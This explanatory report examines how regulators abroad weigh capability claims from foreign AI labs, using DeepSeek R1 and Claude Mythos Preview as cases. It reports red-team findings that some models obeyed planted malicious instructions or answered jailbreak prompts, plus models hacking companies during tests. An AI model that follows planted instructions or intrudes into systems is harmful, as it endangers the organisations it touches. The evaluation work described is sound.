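# How national regulators respond to a capability announcement from a foreign AI lab

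## What a regulator can learn about a model built abroad

A capability announcement is a developer's public statement that its AI model can do something new and consequential, made before outsiders can check it. Governments everywhere can read it the same day, but the model stays on the developer's computers, and a regulator in another country usually has no right to run it. That regulator's first decisions about banks and other sectors therefore rest largely on what the company and its chosen partners are willing to disclose.

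Suppose a company abroad says its unreleased model can break into widely used software, including software that banks run. A bank supervisor, which licenses and oversees banks, must decide by next week whether to act. If the claim is true and the supervisor waits, attackers with a similar model may break in first. If the claim is inflated and the supervisor demands an emergency programme, banks will pull security staff off more important work. Supervisors were in roughly this position in April 2026, when the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. Two weeks later, several large US banks had the model, but senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution that did, according to *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026).

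### The terms of a hacking claim

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For instance, a program might fail to check the length of an incoming message, so an overlong one spills into a part of memory that controls what the computer does next. An exploit is the code or method an attacker uses to break in through such a flaw. A patch is the software maker's fix, which protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about, so no patch exists yet. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to prepare.

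These distinctions matter when a supervisor reads an announcement. Finding a vulnerability is easier than writing a working exploit for it, because many flaws sit in code that an attacker cannot reach or behind some other protection. Patches also create risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. A model that speeds up this work shortens the time a bank has to install the fix, even if the model never finds a zero-day.

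Testers measure hacking skill in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag task, they hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Each task tests one skill in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the model must carry out many such steps in sequence. One range, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built and named "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

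### Who responds, and how far their powers reach

A bank supervisor can demand documents from the banks it licenses and send inspectors into them. An AI developer in another country holds no such licence, so the supervisor ordinarily has no power over it.

The European Union has partly closed this gap with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which lets the EU's financial authorities designate a technology supplier as critical. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that a lead overseer may then request information from the supplier, investigate and inspect it, and issue recommendations, with financial penalties in specified circumstances. The authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December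 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable. Even then, the fit would be imperfect, because designation depends on how much the financial sector relies on a supplier, and an attacker can use a model against a bank that has never bought anything from its developer.

A finance ministry can convene domestic banks and ask a foreign government or company for access to a model, but the request is diplomatic and the company may decline. National cyber agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gather information on threats and publish protective advice. A foreign developer may brief these agencies but is generally not obliged to.

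Data protection authorities formally have wider jurisdiction over foreign companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers a company with no office in the Union if it offers services to people there or monitors their behaviour, and the authorities can demand explanations and halt the processing of personal data. These powers are useful for regulating a chatbot app with local users, but of little use for an unreleased model whose danger is its ability to find flaws in code.

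### Safety institutes and the terms of their access

Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain set up the first, named the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The American one followed from an executive order that year. The Commerce Department placed it within NIST, the US standards agency, and it is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* records that the two bodies agreed early on to test models jointly and share access to them.

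The British institute and the American CAISI both test models by agreement with the developer. The British institute works "in voluntary collaboration" with companies and had tested over 30 models by October 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after the government had renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The EU's AI Office is unusual because it also has regulatory powers.

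Few governments have even voluntary access. Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that AISI could test almost every frontier model from Western companies before release, and that only the United States could do the same, as Sandle reported. If Narayan was right, the best independent evidence any other country can get before a release is a test that someone else ran. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and run them. In a 2025 letter, published as UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, a minister told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", but the institute still needs the developer's consent to test a closed model from abroad.

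A regulator may also need the consent of the developer's government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review, so that American systems could be secured first, according to a Reuters account of Politico's reporting (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counts this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. By 11 October the administration had withdrawn the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed by Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The request was made even though Britain is one of the two countries with the best access to models and the US is its closest testing partner.

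Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has been tested. When asked in January 2026 which developers had given AISI early access, Narayan said the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). If a foreign supervisor hears nothing from the UK government, the model may be untested, or AISI may have tested it and found it unremarkable.

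### The evidence, from weakest to strongest

The weakest evidence is the developer's own claim. S&P Global (2026), for example, quotes Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". A developer chooses which results to publish and when, and it has products to sell. It also has a legitimate reason to withhold proof, since publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is being careful or has little to show. Some announcements also claim less than they seem to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show the models had crossed a capability threshold. A developer that cannot rule out a capability has reason to add safeguards, but a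 supervisor would be wrong to read its statement as a finding that the model has that capability.

A briefing gives officials the same evidence and a chance to ask questions. The developer decides whom to invite, what to show and usually what the guests may repeat. An official who watches a model break into one server does not learn how many earlier attempts failed or how much a human helped, unless someone in the room knows to ask. When one ministry relays the company's account to another, officials can also mistake it for a second, independent source.

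Partners with access can provide clearly better evidence because they can report what the model did on real systems. In April 2026 the partners were the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive work, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their evidence mostly stays private. Large US banks put together secretive teams to work with Mythos, and many dealt directly with federal intelligence agencies, according to Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026). The developer picks the partners, and each mainly sees what the model does on its own systems. Partners may also have a stake in what they report. Sims and colleagues found banks without access asking whether JPMorgan, an early partner, had gained an advantage.

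With a safety institute's test, someone other than the developer designs the questions. Control is still divided, because the developer decides which version the testers get and for how long. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rank outside assessments on four levels by how little they take on the company's word:

- The first level, which they called the peak of practice in January 2026, is a review of one system over a few weeks. The reviewers can query several versions of the model and see a limited amount of internal information.
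- The second takes months and looks at the company's practices as well as its models.
- At the third and fourth the auditors try to detect deliberate deception, and at the fourth they could rule out any that mattered. Neither is feasible yet.

Reviews at the lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these reviews, and that a sound finding about one version of a model may not hold for another with different tools or filters.

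A test's design can also make a model look more or less capable than it is. AI Security Institute staff found that Mythos Preview could complete their simulated corporate attack, but the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm, so they could not say whether it could break into a well-defended system. They also capped the amount of text the model could process on each attempt, and its performance was still rising at the cap, so an attacker with more money or patience might get more out of it.

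The authority's own test is better still, because it can cover what matters locally, such as the payment software its banks use. This requires access to the model and staff who know how to test it thoroughly. Staff with little practice may fail to draw out an ability the model has and wrongly report that the model poses no concern. This is a serious worry for financial authorities, of which only two in ten reported advanced adoption of AI in a survey covered by Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

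An observed attack shows that a model can do harm outside a laboratory, but this evidence comes too late to help the first victims. Investigators may also struggle to show that an attacker used AI at all, let alone which model. While a developer restricts access to a model, the absence of attacks is weak evidence about what other people could do with it. The developer may also control the evidence about attacks that do happen. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Sandle reported. The intrusions were real, and the public account of them came from Anthropic itself.

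### The instruments, by rising force

What an authority does with such evidence can be anything from a few words to a prohibition:

1. Public statement: the authority says what it thinks of the risk and requires nothing.
2. Meeting with firms: officials question executives or pass on a warning, often in private.
3. Advisory: an official notice recommends protective steps without creating a new legal duty.
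4. Supervisory letter: a supervisor tells the firms it licenses what it expects of them.
5. Information request: the authority asks for documents or answers, sometimes with the legal power to compel them.
6. Binding order: the authority requires someone to do or stop doing something, on pain of a penalty.
7. Ban: the authority forbids the use or supply of a product, in government offices or across the country.

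Most of these measures apply to domestic firms. A regulator that cannot compel the foreign developer can still tell banks to patch their software faster. The burden of responding to an uncertain claim then falls on companies that had no part in making it.

The lower steps carry more weight than their legal form suggests. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic unveiled Project Glasswing, US regulators called the heads of five large banks to the Treasury. The meeting produced no official record, and the bankers left with no indication of what they were now obliged to do, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. A bank that suffers a breach after such a meeting will struggle to argue that it was not warned. Australia's market and prudential regulators published an account of their own roundtable, where the participants' main message was that the industry had to move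 from awareness to action (ASIC). By contrast, a group convened by the Bank of England in London declared the industry "prepared" two weeks after the Mythos announcement (Bloomberg, *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026).

Supervisory letters fall in the middle of the scale. In Australia, the prudential regulator APRA wrote to every firm it oversees on 30 April 2026 about weaknesses in how they manage AI (APRA (2026)). The law firm Clayton Utz told clients that enforcement "sits in reserve" for firms that fail to manage the risks (Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*). APRA warns in the letter that models such as Claude Mythos will probably make attacks more frequent and faster, but the letter's findings come from a review APRA carried out in late 2025, months before the announcement. A document that mentions an announcement may therefore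 have been largely under way before it.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, classifies its instruments by legal effect, in a list reproduced on the compliance site AML-CFT. Directives bind a single firm and notices bind a class of firms, and breaking either can be a criminal offence. Circulars have no legal effect. Ignoring guidelines is not an offence, but MAS may take it into account when it assesses how risky a firm is. For a bank under continuing supervision, a recommendation can therefore differ little from an order in practice.

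Supervisors can also respond by asking for less. After the Mythos announcement, Claims Journal reported, US bank regulators paused some of their cybersecurity examinations.

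## DeepSeek R1, January 2025: quick bans on an app, later tests of the model

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. It also offered R1 free through a website and a phone app, which millions of people installed within days. On 27 January US technology shares fell sharply. The chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value, the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

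The DeepSeek app sends whatever a user types to the company's servers, where the model runs. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any data. Any government with suitable hardware could therefore have tested R1 from the first day without asking anyone, but the early official measures dealt almost entirely with the app.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

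Outsiders could check R1's abilities by running it, but they could not check its reported training cost of about $5.6 million that way. If that was the full cost of a model near the frontier, far more companies and governments could afford to build one, and they might need fewer Nvidia chips than investors had assumed.

The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 on a different model, V3. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. This covered the final training of V3, and DeepSeek said it had left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also omits salaries and uses an assumed rent instead of what DeepSeek paid for its chips.

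DeepSeek then made R1 by training V3's base version further, as Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* confirms. In a *Nature* paper of September 2025, DeepSeek put the computing cost of this further training at $294,000. It has also acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned indirectly from those models, and DeepSeek's figure excludes what OpenAI spent to develop them.

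Engineers elsewhere could judge whether 2.788 million chip-hours was plausible for training a model of V3's size, but only DeepSeek knew how much it had spent on the work that made that run possible. The $5.6 million was a reasonable estimate of what the run itself cost, but much of the public discussion treated it as the cost of building R1 from nothing.

### The first official responses

Italy acted first. The lawyer D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, traces the case to a complaint from Altroconsumo, a consumer organisation that had examined DeepSeek's terms and how its service worked. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected, why, and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to reply (Garante, 2025).

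The companies replied on 30 January that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The authority found this reply wholly inadequate and ordered them the same day to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

The Garante's legal reasoning was mainly about data protection rather than AI. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from the Italian app stores by 30 January, but the website still worked, so the Garante concluded that the companies were serving Italians and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied to them. They had no representative in the EU, which the GDPR requires, and their privacy policy stated that users' data went to China. The Garante acted under Article 58(2)(f), which lets regulators limit or ban data processing. The order, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio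 2025* (2025), describes the limitation as definitive but allows further measures once the investigation ends.

South Korea's measure was milder. New downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February 2025. Formally, DeepSeek itself paused them while it worked with the Personal Information Protection Commission, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). People who already had the app could keep using it, and the commission only advised them not to enter personal information, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* reports. The website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025).

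On 24 April the commission announced that DeepSeek, when it launched in January, had sent users' data and the text of their prompts to companies in China and the United States without consent, according to Reuters' *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent* (2025). The app returned to the stores four days later. DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy to refer to South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act and issued a Korean version, though Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted only part of the government's recommendations.

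Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek for government use but not for the public. Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies on 31 January not to use DeepSeek, and the premier announced a ban for government departments on 3 February, both citing information security. Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory direction on 4 February under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's internal security rules. It required agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and block its web services. A government can do this without finding that DeepSeek broke the law, because it is deciding what its own staff may install. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* reports that several US states, including Texas and New York, imposed similar bans, but that the federal government had none at that point.

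By late 2026, South Korea's suspension was long over. It is unclear whether Taiwan and Australia still enforce their bans. The Italian order also seems unresolved. In June 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority requested DeepSeek to provide information* still ended with the decision of 30 January 2025. The order does not appear to have blocked access from Italy. In a decision issued at least nine months after the order, Italy's competition authority, AGCM, describes DeepSeek's chat page as accessible from Italy since November 2023.

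That decision closed a separate consumer-law case about whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its answers could be wrong. The authority ended its investigation around the start of 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings, according to PYMNTS's *Italy Closes Antitrust Probe Into DeepSeek After AI Disclosure Commitments* (2026). This was one of the few early responses that concerned what the model produced. DeepSeek cooperated this time, although it had told the Garante in January 2025 that it did not operate in Italy.

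### Why data protection law

The simplest explanation is that authorities already had the law and the evidence. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models did not apply until August 2025, and South Korea's AI law took effect only in January 2026. The GDPR, by contrast, had been in force since 2018, and it let the Garante go from first question to binding order in two days. Its staff did not have to run any tests, because DeepSeek had disclosed in its own privacy policy that it stored data in China. In *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, Romano attributes the order to the opacity of DeepSeek's data practices, which the company had declined to explain.

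Some observers suspected, with some reason, that privacy was a pretext for acting against a Chinese company. In an interview that D'Ottavio quotes, one of the Garante's four board members contrasted European data protection with a system "subordinated to state control in China". The Chinese foreign ministry urged South Korea not to "politicize" trade. But the Garante had also restricted OpenAI's ChatGPT over similar concerns in 2023, as mtm.az's *Italy blocks access to Chinese AI app DeepSeek over privacy concerns* notes. The South Korean commission let DeepSeek return after a little over ten weeks, and a government that wanted the company out for political reasons would hardly have settled for a better privacy policy.

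The more serious weakness is that data protection law applies to services that handle people's data and hardly covers a file of weights. If R1 had been good enough at hacking to help criminals rob banks, the Italian order would not have stopped them from downloading it. An Italian hospital could have kept its data from going to China by running R1 on its own servers, but it would still have had any flaws in the model itself, such as a tendency to obey instructions that an attacker had planted in an incoming email. A privacy policy would not reveal such a flaw, so someone had to test the model for it.

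### The first public government test

CAISI, the American safety institute, published its evaluation on 30 September 2025, 253 days after R1's release. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. The main results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

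- The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow planted malicious instructions. (An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks, such as sorting email.)
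- With a common method for getting round refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

CAISI later published scores for the original R1, the model that had alarmed the markets in January, alongside its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. R1 nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, scoring 87.5% to GPT-5's 89.8%. It did much worse on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where it solved 16.7% of the tasks, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Opus 4.

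The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation was a task set in President Trump's AI Action Plan. Readers outside the US and China have good reason to ask whether an agency with this brief would publish results favorable to DeepSeek.

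The choice of comparisons is more questionable than the scores. All four American models came out between May and August 2025, so R1 trailed them partly because it was older. The evaluation does not show how R1 compared with the American models available in January 2025, which a government considering a ban that month would have wanted to know. The cost finding also depends on which American model CAISI chose as the reference.

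However, anyone could download the same weights and rerun the public benchmarks, so inventing numbers would have been a foolish risk. CAISI has also since published findings that don't fit Lutnick's message. CAISI (2026), its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that the Chinese model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that publicly known attacks never succeeded in hijacking that Chinese model. Both are reasons to trust the measurements while discounting the secretary's interpretation of them.

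The eight-month wait for CAISI's results made no difference to the Garante or the South Korean commission, because no benchmark score would have changed where the data went. It probably did little harm to national security either, given R1's weak hacking scores, although that was luck as far as the public record shows. It did hurt people building products. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and the end of September, so many developers had adopted them before CAISI published its figures on planted instructions.

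Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had filled part of the gap by publishing a test of R1's safeguards on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the model's release. R1 failed badly. Some governments may also have known more than they published. UK AISI, the British institute, mentioned in July 2026 that it had tested open-weight models internally during 2025.

### Faster tests of later Chinese models

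CAISI has been much quicker since. The dates below come from its own publications, except the last, which comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and its rival Z.ai makes the GLM models.

| Model | Released | CAISI's public assessment | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
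| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 |

CAISI and the British institute published their joint test of Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited this early test, so the testers could run only some of their evaluations. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They also ran it on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. From these results, other governments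 could tell that the model trailed the frontier and could still be dangerous to a small, badly defended company.

These tests also suggest that developers' announcements can overstate a model's abilities or leave some out. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which the agency had fixed in advance and which included private tests, it performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old. Z.ai published no hacking results when it announced GLM-5.2, but CAISI found that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. A regulator that relied on developers to announce dangerous abilities would have missed this.

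Independent tests can go wrong too. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores the attack code it writes from 0 to 16. GLM-5.3 first averaged 0.61, well below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80. Staff then read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed how the test software handled the model's reasoning and ran the test again, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 5.22 and GLM-5.2 at 3.37, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

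If the institute had published its first number, it would have told Japanese companies that a strong attack tool was nearly harmless. It had reason to doubt that number because others had already reported that the model was strong. Z.ai reported a score of about 8.70 and CAISI about 9.8, although CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and the Japanese testers allowed one. Three organisations in three countries, with quite different interests, got similar results. Running the full set of tasks cost the Japanese institute an estimated $679 in usage fees, which almost any government with the staff to do it properly could afford.

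The institute cautioned that the score could overstate what GLM-5.3 can do against a real browser. The flaws were already public, so the model's training data may have included solutions, and the test left out a real browser's other protections. The institute also warned that a low score under one set of conditions does not prove that an ability is absent, because attackers can change an open-weight model's tools and settings as they like.

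This kind of cross-checking is the main advantage of open weights for a foreign regulator, but the regulator can do very little about a bad result. Even if DeepSeek had withdrawn its app worldwide, R1 would have remained on thousands of other people's computers. Safeguards offer limited help because a user who runs the model privately can remove them. A developer that keeps its weights private, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, can choose its users and cut them off, but other governments then need its consent to test the model.

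Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave banks and software companies two weeks' notice. CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights came out, when anyone who wanted the model could already have downloaded it.

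## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: what Anthropic claimed and what could be checked

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published an announcement, a long technical post and a 245-page report about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Access to the model was very limited, whereas anyone could download DeepSeek R1 when it came out and see what it could do. Authorities abroad had to work out how much of what Anthropic had published they could check.

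### A restricted model and its partners

Anthropic's 245-page *System Card* (2026) is the company's own account of Mythos Preview's abilities and risks. According to it, staff had used an early version of the model since 24 February and found that it could discover zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic therefore decided to give the model only to a small number of partners for defensive work. The company had never before published a system card for a model it was not making generally available.

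Only about seven of the card's 245 pages deal with hacking. Most of the others cover the model's behaviour, its possible welfare and its scores on unrelated tests, so a bank supervisor would have learned more from the technical post. Anthropic writes that outside groups, "including government organizations", had tested the model for cyber and other risks, but it names none of them in its summary of that testing. In a footnote it adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, did not require it to hold the model back. The restriction was therefore Anthropic's own decision, which it could revise.

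Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of access and names eleven launch partners, all based in the United States. They are Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, and JPMorganChase, the only bank. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

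Anthropic promised these users up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to test those safeguards first on a less capable model.

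### What an outsider could check in April

Anthropic's claims about specific old bugs were the easiest to check. One bug had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic said the maintainers had fixed both. A competent programmer could compare the code before and after each fix and confirm that each flaw was real and old.

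These two bugs were less alarming than their ages suggest. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash the machine but not control it. In the technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rate the FFmpeg flaw below critical and doubt that an attacker could do much with it. They also describe a worse flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let a stranger on the network take full control of a server.

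Outsiders could not tell from the fixes how the model had found the flaws or how often it had failed. Carlini and colleagues report that they ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but they note that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Anthropic's Firefox comparison was harder to check. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and Mozilla had since fixed them. Anthropic then tested whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could turn these known flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

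The 181 are successful attempts, not separate flaws. According to a footnote, the target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox but lacked the browser's sandbox, the barrier that limits the damage when a malicious page takes over part of the browser. The result is strong evidence of progress on one stage of an attack, but it does not mean that Mythos Preview could break into an ordinary user's browser 181 times. Outsiders without access to the model could not repeat the experiment.

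R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) found that Mythos Preview beat the best competitor on all but one of the benchmarks that allowed a comparison, with a median lead of 13.1 points where it led. Anthropic had run the model on all of these benchmarks itself. Some of the hacking tests had also become too easy to show the limits of the model's ability. Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, where R1 had solved only 16.7%.

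That was one reason Anthropic's researchers turned to zero-days. Another was that a model cannot have memorised the solution to a flaw nobody knows about. Zero-days are a better test of ability, but they make the results hard for outsiders to check.

### Thousands of flaws that nobody could see

Anthropic's headline claim was that the model had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical, in every major operating system and every major browser. Readers could easily take this to mean thousands in each. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic said more carefully that the model had found thousands in all, "including some in every major operating system and web browser".

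Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. Describing the rest in public would have helped attackers, so outsiders could not check them yet. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the maintainer about 90 days before they publish. Anthropic allowed itself up to 135 days, counted from the day it reported the flaw, so flaws still waiting for review had no deadline.

As a partial substitute for proof, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of some of their findings. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a document. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash or write a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can confirm that the company already had that document in April, but until then, as the researchers admit, the documents could be empty.

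Carlini and colleagues also supported the claim with reviews by security contractors Anthropic had hired. The contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. From this, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the full set contained over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. However, Anthropic was sending the contractors the most severe findings first, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest.

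### The meeting at the US Treasury

US officials acted before outsiders could have verified much of this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell led the Treasury meeting with the bank chiefs and warned them about Mythos. News of the meeting came out days later, and some accounts were vague about the date. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell all put it on Tuesday, 7 April.

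The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Bloomberg. None of their banks was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. JPMorgan was a launch partner, and its chief executive was invited but could not attend.

Authorities abroad had some good reasons to treat the meeting as evidence. Anthropic had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials, so they might know more than the company had published. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence suggested a risk to the whole financial system. The administration also had no obvious wish to promote Anthropic's product, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court.

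Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on television and said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". In the system card, Anthropic presents the restriction as its own decision. If Hassett was right, the US government had taken the claims seriously enough to seek a say in the release.

But the officials may have known little beyond what Anthropic had told them. A warning also has little downside, and a careful official would give one even if the claims were only fairly likely to be true. The meeting was also easier to arrange than the word "summoned" suggests. Hassett said in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) that the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings that day.

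The Treasury meeting itself soon became a reason to act. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo sent to clients on 15 April, cited the meeting's urgency alongside Anthropic's own description of the danger. By Friday 10 April the Bank of Canada had met Canada's major lenders, and the Bank of England was reportedly planning something similar. The Treasury and Canadian meetings may both have been based on what Anthropic had said, so neither was clearly independent evidence.

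### What the published fixes confirmed

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, made the first outside count in mid-April. He searched the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known software flaws, and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, but he could tie only the FreeBSD flaw explicitly to Glasswing (Garrity, 2026, *Tracking CVEs Attributed to Anthropic Researchers and Project Glasswing*).

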